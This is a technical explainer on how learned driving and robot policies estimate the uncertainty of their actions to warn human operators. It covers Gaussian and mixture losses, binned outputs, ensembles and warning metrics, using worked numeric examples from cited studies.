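# Policies that estimate the uncertainty of their own actions, and their use in warning human operators

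## What the policy must report and what a warning must achieve

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A learned policy is typically a neural network trained on recorded examples of good behaviour or through trial and error. Such policies steer cars, move robot arms and choose the next step for software agents built on language models. All of them sometimes fail, and in many applications a person, the operator, supervises the system and can take over, correct it or stop it. Operators cannot watch everything with full attention, so researchers have looked for a number that the system can compute alongside each action and that rises with the policy's uncertainty. When the number passes a chosen threshold, the system warns the operator.

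The running example is a car that keeps its lane. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, built one in the Udacity driving simulator. Its network takes the image from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering angle between −25 and +25 degrees. One version outputs a single angle. Another divides the range into 200 intervals of a quarter of a degree and outputs a probability for each. These probabilities form an action distribution, written $p(a \mid o)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, write a robot's policy in the same form, except that $a$ is a short sequence of future movements and $o$ can include the last few observations.

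*Marginally calibrated response distributions for end-to-end learning in autonomous driving* (2021) points out that networks that steer directly from camera images typically output only the expected angle. If the road forks, and half of the recorded drivers steer 15 degrees left while the other half steer 15 degrees right, a network trained to minimise the average squared error outputs the mean, zero degrees, and the car drives straight at the kerb between the two roads. An action distribution with one peak on each side would have shown both options.

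### Two reasons to be unsure

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the definitions that most later work uses. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observations, while epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in the model that enough data would remove. *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing* (2023) applies both terms to driving, where uncertainty is aleatoric if the expert driver acts differently on the same input and epistemic if the camera image lies outside the training data.

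The fork is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, because a thousand more recordings of it would still show drivers going either way. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a policy on real drives in Switzerland to predict steering angle and speed. It failed more often at intersections, in part because it had no information about where the driver was heading. More footage would not have helped, but adding the planned route as an input would have, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, or irreducible, only relative to what the policy observes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about language-model agents, which can sometimes reduce apparently irreducible noise by repeating a query to an unreliable service.

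Driving in snow creates epistemic uncertainty for a policy trained only in sunny weather. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained lane-keeping networks on more than 32,000 images of sunny weather and tested their monitors on drives in rain, fog, snow and darkness. Snowy images in the training set would have reduced the uncertainty in snow. But the action distribution does not necessarily widen when the snow begins, because its probabilities come from weights fitted to sunny roads. Michelmore and colleagues warn that such probabilities can be high on inputs far from the training data. They give the example of a network trained only on highways, which still returns a steering angle when it receives an image of a dirt track. Detecting this uncertainty takes an additional method, such as an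 ensemble, which is a set of policies trained separately on the same task whose disagreement serves as the estimate.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. For agents, Lin and colleagues pair an ambiguous request with a clarifying question, and missing knowledge with looking the fact up or deferring to someone else. The car would similarly ask for the route at the fork and hand over control in the snow. An operator who sees only a single score that adds both kinds together can't tell whether to give a route or take control.

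### Uncertainty, failure and risk

The spread of an action distribution describes the policy's output, but an operator cares about whether the car will leave the road and how bad that would be. The policy should therefore distinguish uncertainty about the action from the probability of failure, and both from risk, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the resulting harm. A 5% chance of hitting a cyclist is a much greater risk than a 5% chance of brushing a grass verge, although the probability of failure is the same. Recordings of human steering angles contain no measure of harm, so a policy that only imitates them needs a separate estimate of harm to calculate risk.

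The probability of failure is also meaningful only once failure is defined, and definitions vary. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts an episode as failed if the robot does not complete its task. Grewal and colleagues count a failure when the car leaves the track. Hecker and colleagues count one whenever the policy's predicted steering angle or speed differs from the human driver's by more than a tolerance, which in the strictest version is 5 degrees or 2 km/h. Under that rule, a car that turns left at a fork where the human turned right has failed, even if both roads were safe. Their failure predictor therefore presumably learns to flag some situations that are ambiguous but not dangerous.

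High uncertainty is common even when there is no danger, because several actions may all be safe. A robot clearing a table may pick up any of several objects first, or pass an obstacle on either side, and Römer and colleagues observe that the variance of its sampled actions is therefore a poor indicator of whether it will succeed. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) notes that the same is true at a finer scale, where a robot's movements can be noisy even though all of them lead to a good outcome. Its method therefore requests help based on whether the sampled actions fit the requested task, regardless of how much they vary.

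The opposite case, a confident error, is worse because the operator gets no warning. Suppose snow covers the lane markings and the network mistakes the edge of a snowbank for the line. It may put 95% of its probability on a steering angle that leads into the ditch. Grewal and colleagues cite neural networks' tendency to make unexpected errors with high confidence as a main reason for monitoring them.

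In simulated driving, a policy's uncertainty was strongly associated with failure but predicted it imperfectly. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, sorted about 113,000 runs of individual vehicles by epistemic uncertainty and counted collisions, departures from the road and unfinished routes as failures. The failure rate rose from 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth of runs to 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth, where about 85% of runs still succeeded. Their score combines uncertainty about the action with the spread in the network's estimates of how well the drive will go, so it is more closely related to the outcome than an action distribution alone would be.

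A predictor can be trained to estimate the probability of failure directly. Hecker and colleagues trained a separate predictor on the recorded errors of their driving policy and compared it with an uncertainty score computed from the policy itself. When both handed the same share of driving time to the human, the trained predictor removed more failures, which they attribute to its being trained for that purpose. Such a predictor needs failures to learn from. Hecker and colleagues could collect them easily because they counted any disagreement with a recorded human driver as a failure. For physical robots, Römer and colleagues argue, producing failures on purpose would often endanger the machine and its surroundings, and no collection would cover all the ways of failing. Uncertainty is attractive mainly because it can be estimated without examples of failure.

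### What makes a warning useful

A warning has to come before the failure, leave enough time to act, and be rare enough that the operator still takes notice. Any one of these is easy to achieve at the expense of the others. Römer and colleagues illustrate this with two degenerate monitors. One classifies the episode only at its last moment, which is highly accurate but too late to be useful. The other flags every episode at the first step, so its detection time is perfect but its warnings are worthless. They propose a score that penalises both monitors, in which a correct warning after a fraction $d$ of the maximum episode length counts as $1-d$ instead of 1.

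How early a warning must come depends on speed. Grewal and colleagues, whose car drives at 30 mph, look for warnings up to three seconds before a failure, because earlier simulator studies indicated that this is enough time to avoid it. The car covers about 40 metres in that time. Three seconds may not be enough for a driver whose attention was elsewhere. However, requiring earlier warnings means that fewer failures are detected. In mild rain, fog and snow, an ensemble of 50 networks caught every failure one second ahead but only 70% of them three seconds ahead.

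Hecker and colleagues build the lead time into the training target. Their predictor learns to flag a scene if the policy will make an error at any point in the next two seconds. This is a sensible design, but the two-second window includes the present moment, so a warning that arrives at the same time as the error still counts as correct.

Warnings need to be rare. Michelmore and colleagues chose a threshold that caught 81% of the unsafe steering angles in a set of 200 hand-labelled images but also flagged 28% of the safe ones. Those rates are respectable for a classifier of single images, but their simulator delivers about six images a second. If each image over the threshold triggered a warning, a car driving safely would send between one and two warnings every second. Hecker and colleagues doubt that drivers would accept even occasional requests to take over, because they would have to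 watch the road constantly, and many would prefer no automation.

### The measures

Suppose the lane-keeping car makes 1,000 drives and leaves the road in 20 of them. The system sends a warning in 50 drives, and in 16 of those the car later leaves the road.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (recall) | Share of failures that a warning preceded | 16 of 20, or 80% |
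| False alarm rate | Share of failure-free periods or episodes with a warning | 34 of 980, or 3.5% |
| Precision | Share of warnings that a failure followed | 16 of 50, or 32% |
| Lead time | Time between a warning and the failure it announces | Seconds from the warning to the road edge |
| AUROC | Probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success | 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect ordering |
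| Expected calibration error | Average gap between stated probability and observed frequency | 0 if drives given a 10% chance of failure fail 10% of the time, and likewise at every other value |

Comparing false alarm rates between two studies requires knowing the unit over which each rate is counted. A rate of 1% per drive is modest, but 1% per second of driving means 36 false alarms an hour. Precision also depends on how rare failures are.

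Robotics papers often report detection time instead of lead time. Detection time is measured forward from the start of the episode, while lead time is measured back from the failure and so requires the failure to have happened at a specific moment. A crash has such a moment, but an uncompleted task may not. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* labels whole episodes so that nobody has to mark the moment of failure.

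To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups by their stated probability and takes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert f_m - p_m \rvert,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$, $f_m$ the share of them that ended in failure and $p_m$ their average stated probability. The result depends somewhat on the number of groups, as Lin and colleagues caution.

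A system can have a low calibration error without being able to tell which drives will fail. Suppose it states a 2% chance of failure before each of the 1,000 drives, and 20 of them fail. Its calibration error is zero because the failure rate is exactly 2%. Yet any threshold below 2% produces a warning on every drive, any threshold above 2% produces none, and the AUROC is 0.5. Lin and colleagues state more generally that a constant prediction equal to the average rate is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which cases will go wrong. Such a prediction lacks what statisticians call resolution, the separation of easy cases from hard ones.

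The same caution applies to the calibration error of 0.014 that Marvi and colleagues report on held-out scenarios, after using a fitted curve to convert their uncertainty score into a probability of failure. Collisions, departures from the road and unfinished routes together affected under 4% of the vehicles, so always predicting the average failure rate would have scored even better. The rise in the failure rate from 1% in the least uncertain runs to 15% in the most uncertain is more persuasive evidence, because a constant prediction could not distinguish between those runs.

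Conversely, a badly calibrated score can support good warnings. Halving every stated probability ruins the calibration but does not change the order of the drives, so the AUROC stays the same, and the engineer can keep the same warnings by halving the threshold. Calibration becomes necessary when the system combines a probability with a harm to estimate risk, because an error in the probability then makes the risk estimate wrong.

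These definitions also determine the order of the work. An engineer first chooses and trains an estimate of uncertainty, then sets a threshold on it, then tests the resulting warnings on failures not used in either step. Hecker and colleagues divided their recordings into three equal parts for this reason, using one to train the driving policy, one to train the failure predictor and one to evaluate both. A policy makes too few errors on its own training data to show how it will fail in use. After the tests, the engineer decides which warnings to send to a person with limited attention. The last step is the handover, in which the operator takes control with whatever lead time is left.

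## Training a policy to predict the spread of its actions

A recording of human driving pairs each camera image with the one steering angle the driver chose, so it has no label for how differently other drivers would have steered at the same spot. A network can still learn this spread if it outputs a variance alongside the steering angle and the training loss ties that variance to the size of the steering errors. Nix and Weigend (1994) worked out how to do this in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, and most later methods are variations on theirs.

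### The Gaussian loss

Given an observation $o$, the network outputs a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, which together describe a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution over actions. The variance has to be positive, so Nix and Weigend's network computes its logarithm and exponentiates the result. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, for each recorded action $a$,

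$$L = \frac{(a-m)^2}{2v} + \frac{1}{2}\log v .$$

A large predicted variance reduces the penalty for errors, but the logarithmic term increases the loss as the variance grows. Without that term, the network could reduce its loss by outputting an enormous variance everywhere.

To find the best variance, hold $m$ fixed, average the loss over the actions that demonstrators take at $o$, and set the derivative to zero:

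$$\frac{1}{2v} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a-m)^2 \mid o]}{2v^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \mathbb{E}[(a-m)^2 \mid o].$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the expected squared error of the predicted mean. The training data has no labels for spread, so the squared error on each example serves as the label, a target that Nix and Weigend describe as "invented". A single squared error is a very noisy label, but the policy produces similar outputs for similar images, so the noise largely averages out over many of them.

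Suppose that drivers on a gentle bend steer 5 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A policy that outputs $m = 5$ does best with $v = 4$. A policy that has learned the bend badly and outputs $m = 2$ does best with $v = 4 + 3^2 = 13$. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-m)^2 \mid o] = \mathrm{Var}(a \mid o) + (\mathbb{E}[a \mid o] - m)^2 ,$$

so the learned variance contains the policy's own misfit as well as the disagreement among drivers. Nix and Weigend made use of this. They trained a network on intensity measurements from a laser whose noise was roughly uniform, and read the differences in predicted variance as a map of where the network fitted badly. Later papers usually call $v$ aleatoric uncertainty, which is accurate only where the network has learned the mean well. A warning based on $v$ would rightly go off at the badly learned bend, but it would be wrong to tell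 the operator that drivers disagree there.

Even a perfect estimate of spread reveals little about the size of any single error. In Nix and Weigend's experiment on synthetic data with a known noise level, the predicted standard deviation had a correlation of 0.55 with the size of the errors. The true standard deviation had a correlation of only 0.58, because a wide distribution also produces many small errors.

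Policies trained through trial and error often output a mean and a variance too, but their variance partly controls how much they explore.

### Why hard cases get neglected

The fault in this loss shows up in the gradient that corrects the mean:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \frac{m-a}{v} .$$

For example, an image of a straight road might have an error of 1 degree and a variance of 1, and an image of a sharp bend might have an error of 10 degrees and a variance of 100. The gradients have sizes 1 and 0.1, so training corrects the small error ten times as strongly as the large one. With a squared-error loss, the sizes would be 1 and 10.

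If drivers do take the sharp bend erratically, this weighting is useful because it limits the influence of noise on what the network learns. Early in training, however, errors are also large wherever the network has not yet learned, and the weighting does not distinguish these errors from noise. Nix and Weigend warned that training could get stuck this way, and they proposed training in three phases. They first train the mean on half the data with a squared-error loss. They then freeze the mean and fit the variance to its squared errors on the other half. Finally, they train both together on a new split.

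Much of the later work skipped the phases and trained both outputs together from the start. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can fail badly even on a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise of 0.01. Training with a squared-error loss reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, while training with the Gaussian loss still gave a poor fit after 10 million. The network first fitted roughly a straight line and raised the variance to cover the remaining error. It then began to follow the curve on one side, where the variance shrank and the points came to dominate the gradient. This had the same effect as sampling the badly fitted side far less often, with the chance of drawing a given point there falling from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

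They found the same neglect in a simulated task where a network predicts how an object will slide after an agent acts on it. The examples with high predicted variance were the most important ones, in which the agent and the object physically interacted. In a robot policy, this fault would produce poor actions at the moment of contact and a high predicted variance that could be mistaken for variation in the demonstrations.

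Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by $v^\beta$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient on the mean becomes

$$\frac{m-a}{v^{\,1-\beta}} .$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the original loss, and at $\beta = 1$ the mean learns exactly as it would from squared error. At $\beta = 0.5$ the straight road and the sharp bend above both get a gradient of size 1. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with 0.5. It cut the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on the sliding task and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 on a simulated pick-and-place robot, and on both the predicted distributions also fitted new data better. But on twelve standard regression datasets, plain squared error still gave the most accurate means overall, and when predicting depth from photographs, $\beta = 0.5$ gave slightly better means but worse distributions. The engineer has to decide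 whether the hard examples are outliers or the ones that matter, because the loss can't determine this.

Later work disagrees about how common the fault is. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppression for datasets in which some target values are rare, as in steering data, where most driving is straight. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026), however, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues mostly did not see the fault when they trained large networks until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that others stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best, which can happen before the network has learned the mean. That can't be the whole explanation, since Seitzer and colleagues' sine wave was still badly fitted after 10 million updates. Large networks may simply avoid a fault that affects small ones.

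### A variance that shrinks to nothing

Jordahn and colleagues are more concerned that a large network can reproduce almost every training action exactly, including the noise. Its training errors then approach zero, and so does the variance that best fits them. On new data, the network still predicts variances near zero, even though its errors are of ordinary size.

The shrunken variances may do only limited damage to warnings, because a threshold needs only the right order of scores. Jordahn and colleagues found that the variances often kept that order, so multiplying them all by one constant, fitted on held-out data, restored a sensible scale. But the raw variances would badly mislead an engineer who read them as values in square degrees.

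Changing the loss does not fix this problem, because the variance still learns from errors on examples that the mean has already fitted. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which studies networks that infer a simulator's parameters from its output, tested β-NLL with $\beta = 1$ and a loss that trains the mean on squared error and the variance on the mean's errors. The networks stayed overconfident with both losses, and β-NLL closed less than a tenth of the gap in test likelihood to the cross-fitted method.

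Some losses do more to protect the mean. *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data, describes one called Faithful, in which learning the variance affects neither the mean nor the network's internal features. This keeps the mean as accurate as ordinary training would, but the features may lack information needed to predict the variance. For example, the average steering angle on a straight road is about zero in both wet and dry weather, so a network trained only on the mean may not learn to detect rain, even if drivers' steering varies more in it. In Jordahn and colleagues' tests on molecules, Faithful usually gave the worst distributions of the methods that learn a variance during training.

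Their own method returns to Nix and Weigend's second phase. They train the mean as usual, freeze the network, and use held-out data to fit a linear output that predicts the variance from features in its intermediate layers. For one molecular property, the method needed only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, to beat networks that had learned the mean and variance together. An engineer could add such an output to an existing policy without retraining it. They tested the method on predicting molecular properties, people's ages from photographs, house prices and the release years of songs. In none of these tasks does a prediction affect the next input, whereas a steering policy's errors move the car to positions that may be missing from the recorded driving.

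### Two safe routes and one Gaussian

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road. Half of the demonstrators steer 10 degrees left (−10) and half steer 10 degrees right (+10), with a standard deviation of 1 degree around each angle. The best-fitting single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of $10^2 + 1 = 101$. As at the fork, no demonstrator took its most probable action, which here is to drive straight into the obstacle. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (Glassner, Gispan and colleagues, General Motors, 2019) uses the same situation to explain giving up squared error for its highway policy.

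The variance of 101 would at least trigger a correct warning. But the variance is high because the demonstrators disagree, and the danger to the car comes from the policy averaging their actions. Correcting the averaging would remove the danger but leave the variance at 101.

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, corrects it by letting the network output several Gaussians and a weight for each:

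$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_k, v_k), \qquad \sum_k \pi_k = 1 .$$

Every weight, mean and variance depends on the observation. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum at the recorded action, and the gradient on each mean is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu_k} = \gamma_k\,\frac{\mu_k - a}{v_k}, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(a;\mu_k,v_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(a;\mu_j,v_j)} .$$

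The factor $\gamma_k$ is the probability that component $k$ produced the action. Once one component has moved towards each route, a demonstration at +10 has a $\gamma$ of almost exactly 1 for the right-hand component and almost 0 for the left-hand one, so it no longer pulls the left-hand mean across the obstacle. At the optimum, the average loss is about 1.19, compared with 2.81 for the single Gaussian (both omit the same constant). The division by $v_k$ remains, so a mixture can also fit hard cases poorly. To reduce instability, Glassner and colleagues freeze the variances during the first rounds of training, among other measures.

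Bishop's example of the problem is a robot arm with two links, which can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down, but the average of two correct sets of joint angles is not necessarily correct. On a simpler task in which some inputs had three valid outputs, a network with three components learned all three, and one with five components gave almost the same result. The two extra components seem to have done little harm because the network can give them negligible weight.

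The car still has to pick one action. Bishop suggests the mean of the component with the largest weight. The car could instead use the point of highest density, but this favours narrow components. If the left route had weight 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the right route had weight 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1 degree, the highest density would be on the right although most demonstrators went left. Bishop adds that sparse data can make a component's variance artificially small, which would distort this choice further. With either rule, the choice can jump between routes from one frame to the next when the two are nearly tied, so a car approaching the obstacle also needs some way to stick to its decision. Glassner and colleagues follow the component with the largest weight and report more than 10 hours of simulated highway driving without a collision. Their system also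 predicts a path instead of a steering angle and puts extra emphasis on rare events, so this result can't be attributed to the mixture alone.

### Splitting the variance of a mixture

The variance of a mixture, which Bishop also derives, splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o) = \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k v_k}_{\text{within components}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between components}}, \qquad \bar\mu = \sum_k \pi_k \mu_k .$$

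For the obstacle, the variance within the routes is 1 and the variance between them is 100.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) interpret the within-component variance as noise in the demonstrations (aleatoric uncertainty) and the between-component variance as the policy's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). If this were right, one pass through one network would be enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Their method took 48 milliseconds, compared with 1,209 milliseconds for a method that runs the network 50 times.

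The obstacle is a counterexample. Both routes are safe, and a million more demonstrations would leave the between-component variance at 100, whereas epistemic uncertainty would fall. Choi and colleagues describe nearly the same scene themselves, with a car ahead and both sides open, and there they class it as high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. Yet their experiments on synthetic functions put it in the part that they call epistemic:

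| Synthetic case | Variance within components | Variance between components |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise in the recorded outputs | High | High or low |
| No training data | High | High |
| Two valid outputs | Low | High |

A high between-component variance can therefore mean missing data or a free choice. The two variances together separate these cases in the table, since only the free choice combines low within-component variance with high between-component variance. It is unclear how far this carries over to camera images. Where there are no data, the loss does not determine whether the components move apart or stay together, and Choi and colleagues found that the result depended on the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large network weights.

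They also tested the split in simulated driving, with traffic recorded on US Highway 101. When the between-component variance exceeded a threshold, a cautious rule-based controller took over.

| Controller | Runs with a collision | Average time | Lane changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 28.3% | 17.4 s | 2.05 |
| Single Gaussian | 15.1% | 17.2 s | 1.38 |
| Mixture of ten | 7.6% | 16.4 s | 1.67 |
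| Mixture, switching on variance between components | 0% | 15.8 s | 1.62 |
| Mixture, switching on variance within components | 0% | 17.5 s | 0.09 |
| Rule-based controller alone | 0% | 18.5 s | 0 |

Predicting a distribution made the driving safer even without switching. Both switching rules prevented all collisions in full traffic, and with the between-component rule the car also drove faster and changed lanes more often. These results are good evidence that the variance is useful for switching, but weak evidence that it measures ignorance. Choi and colleagues set the threshold by hand, and they let the between-component version get within 1.5 metres of the car ahead before it had to fall back, compared with 2.5 metres for the others. A needless switch also delays this car by only a second or two. If the system alerted a human operator instead of switching to the rule-based controller,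 every free choice between two open lanes could cause a false alarm.

### Dividing the actions into bins

A policy can avoid Gaussians altogether by predicting probabilities for bins of steering angles, as Michelmore and colleagues' simulator policy does. The network outputs a score $z_j$ for every bin, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}} .$$

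Training minimises $-\log p_j$ for the bin that contains the recorded angle. Two routes then appear as two peaks, without the need to choose a number of components. However, the loss treats the bins as unrelated categories, so it penalises a prediction in the neighbouring bin as much as one in a distant bin.

The usual measure of spread for such a policy is entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is zero when one bin has all the probability and largest when all bins have equal probability. Entropy ignores the distance between bins. With quarter-degree bins, a single route with a standard deviation of 1 degree has an entropy of about 2.8. Adding a second, equally likely route raises this by $\log 2$, to about 3.5, whether the routes are 20 or 60 degrees apart. The variance rises from 1 to 101 if they are 20 degrees apart, and to 901 if they are 60 degrees apart. An engineer needs the variance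 to flag real disagreement about direction, but may prefer entropy to get fewer warnings at harmless forks.

Entropy also depends on the width of the bins. *Learning Steering Bounds for Parallel Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Paull and colleagues, 2018) divides the steering wheel angle into 15 bins, about 2.5 degrees wide near the centre and 40 degrees wide at the extremes. So a disagreement of 5 degrees can spread over two or more bins on a straight road but fall within one bin in a sharp turn, where the entropy would be zero.

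Balancing the training examples also distorts the predicted probabilities. Amini and colleagues trained on about seven hours of driving, mostly around Boston, and showed the network roughly equal numbers of examples from every bin so that it would not favour driving straight. Balancing divides each bin's probability by the bin's frequency in the recordings, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose 90% of the recorded frames show straight driving and 1% show a sharp left turn, and that at some junction 98% of drivers go straight and 2% turn sharply left. A network that learned perfectly from the balanced examples would give the left turn a probability of about 65%. The peaks are still in the right places, but their heights no longer match how often drivers take each route.

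Amini and colleagues then fit a mixture of Gaussians to the bin probabilities. The fitting starts with ten components and discards the unnecessary ones, leaving three in their example. They argue that a network that outputs the mixture directly would need labels for every component in every image. But Bishop's loss needs only the recorded action, though the engineer must fix a maximum number of components in advance.

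They use the mixture to supervise a human driver. Steering angles within $\omega$ standard deviations of any component's mean count as acceptable, and the system can alert the driver when the steering approaches the edge of this range. If the driver steers outside it, the system applies the angle halfway between the driver's and the nearest acceptable one. In the obstacle example with $\omega = 2$, the acceptable ranges are −12 to −8 and 8 to 12 degrees. If the driver holds the wheel at 2 degrees, the system applies $(2 + 8)/2 = 5$ degrees.

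On a 2-kilometre test track without lane markings, the system left a careful driver alone 97% of the time and intervened in 91% of attempts to do something dangerous, such as driving off the road. Most of its mistakes came on tight turns, where the same $\omega$ made the acceptable range too narrow or too wide. In this system, a wider predicted spread widens the acceptable range, so the system defers to the driver when it is uncertain. If the network predicted a narrow spread around the wrong action, the system would pull a correct driver towards the error.

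### Policies whose spread has to be sampled

Diffusion and flow policies, now common in robotics, have no output for variance or for the probability of an action. They start from random noise and turn it into an action, or a sequence of actions, over several steps. In a typical flow policy, training takes a recorded action $a$ and random noise $\varepsilon$, blends them into

$$a_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,a ,$$

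and trains the network to predict the direction $a - \varepsilon$ from the blend, the time $t$ and the observation. A diffusion policy similarly learns to estimate the noise in a corrupted action and removes it a little at a time.

These networks usually train on squared error, the same loss that made the single-output policy steer into the obstacle, but it doesn't cause that problem here. At $t = 0$ the blend is pure noise, so the best prediction points towards the average of both routes. Later blends lie closer to one route, so the network averages mainly over actions on that side. Each sample therefore drifts left or right and ends near −10 or +10.

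To measure the spread, the system has to draw several actions from different noise and calculate their variance. Two samples land on the same route half the time, and their variance is then near 1 instead of 101. With ten samples, the chance that all of them take the same route is 1 in 512. But if only one demonstrator in ten went left, ten samples would miss the left route about 35% of the time. Each sample takes several passes through the network, although a graphics processor can compute many samples in parallel. Römer and colleagues observed that the variance is also high at harmless choices, so some monitors compare whole sequences of sampled actions instead.

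### Far from the training data

The derivation of the best variance averaged over the actions that demonstrators take at $o$. If the demonstrations include nothing similar to $o$, there are no actions to average over, and the training data do not constrain the variance that the policy predicts there.

Suppose that brighter training images tended to show open roads with little variation in steering, and that the network learned $\log v = -2b$, where brightness $b$ ranges from 0 to 1 in the training images. The predicted standard deviation then falls from 1 degree in the darkest training images to 0.37 in the brightest. A snowy road with $b = 2$ gets a standard deviation of 0.14 degrees, smaller than for any training image, even though the training data contained no snow and the predicted mean may be far from the correct steering angle.

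The estimate can be too small, even on data similar to the training data. In Nix and Weigend's test, 12% of the errors on new measurements from the same laser were larger than two predicted standard deviations, compared with 5% in training. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic test, the uncertainty estimated by running a single-Gaussian network 50 times with random parts switched off hardly rose in the region from which they had removed all the data.

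Jordahn and colleagues explain why Gaussian outputs are particularly unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier whose outputs change smoothly must pass through 50% as it switches from one answer to the other, so it is at least uncertain near the boundary. But a Gaussian's mean and variance are separate outputs, so the mean can move from left to right while the variance stays tiny. Bins offer only limited protection, because the classifier can be more confident farther from the boundary, and a snowy image may lie far from it. More recordings of dry roads would improve the variance estimates on dry roads but leave those in snow just as arbitrary.

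## Measuring what the policy has not learned

A single policy's predicted spread is arbitrary in conditions missing from its training data, so the system needs another way to estimate what the policy has not learned. It can compare the outputs of several policies trained on the same data, or compare the new observation with those in the training set.

For small models, a formula can make the correction. Pignat and Calinon (2019), in *Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model for Robotic Policy Imitation*, fit a mixture of Gaussians to a robot's demonstrated states and commands. An ordinary fit keeps only the best parameters, and its entropy reflects only how much the demonstrations vary. A Bayesian fit averages over all plausible parameters, which multiplies the variance of each component, up to a constant, by

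$$\frac{\nu + z^2}{\nu + d},$$

where $d$ is the number of state dimensions, $z$ is the distance from the component's centre in standard deviations, and $\nu$ grows with the amount of data. With $d = 1$ and $\nu = 10$, the factor is 0.9 at the centre and 10 at ten standard deviations. In ten attempts to put a peg into a hole, the imitation policy alone succeeded four times. It succeeded eight times when Pignat and Calinon combined it with a second policy that steers back towards demonstrated states, weighting each by its certainty.

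Large neural networks have no such formula, so engineers approximate the average with a handful of networks.

### Disagreement between separately trained policies

Policies trained through trial and error need a separate uncertainty estimate even more, because the spread of their actions is partly there to encourage exploration during training. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, use Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that rewards a policy both for completing the task and for keeping its action distribution wide, so that it keeps trying alternatives. A distribution trained for exploration does not capture how uncertain the policy is about its actions, as the longer paper *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) also points out. The method in both papers, Bayesian Controller Fusion, therefore uses the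 variance of an ensemble.

Suppose three policies, trained from different random starting weights, receive the same image and predict steering angles of 2, 3 and 10 degrees, each with a variance of 1. Treated as an equally weighted mixture, they have a mean of 5 degrees and a variance of

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m v_m}_{\text{average variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} = 1 + \frac{9 + 4 + 25}{3} = 1 + 12.7 = 13.7 .$$

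The disagreement of 12.7 estimates epistemic uncertainty. On a familiar bend, the three policies might predict 4.9, 5 and 5.1 degrees, and the disagreement would fall to 0.007. Rana and colleagues use the total, which includes each policy's exploration noise, so that the robot keeps exploring during training after the policies converge. A warning about what the policy has not learned should use only the disagreement.

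Each member of an ensemble learns the whole distribution of demonstrated actions, whereas the components of Choi and colleagues' single network each cover part of it. If every member has learned that drivers pass on both sides, their predictions agree.

Bayesian Controller Fusion combines the policy's action with that of a handcrafted controller, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the policy suggests a steering angle of 5 degrees with a variance of 13.7, and the controller suggests 0 degrees with a variance of 1, the combined angle is $5 / (1 + 13.7) = 0.34$ degrees. On the familiar bend, where the policy's variance is also about 1, the combined angle is about 2.5 degrees.

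Rana and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and ran them on real robots without further training. They tested two routes through a cluttered office, and a single policy collided on both. The combined system completed both routes in less than half the time the handcrafted controller needed. Two routes are little evidence, but on one of them the ensemble's variance rose in the area where the single policy had crashed.

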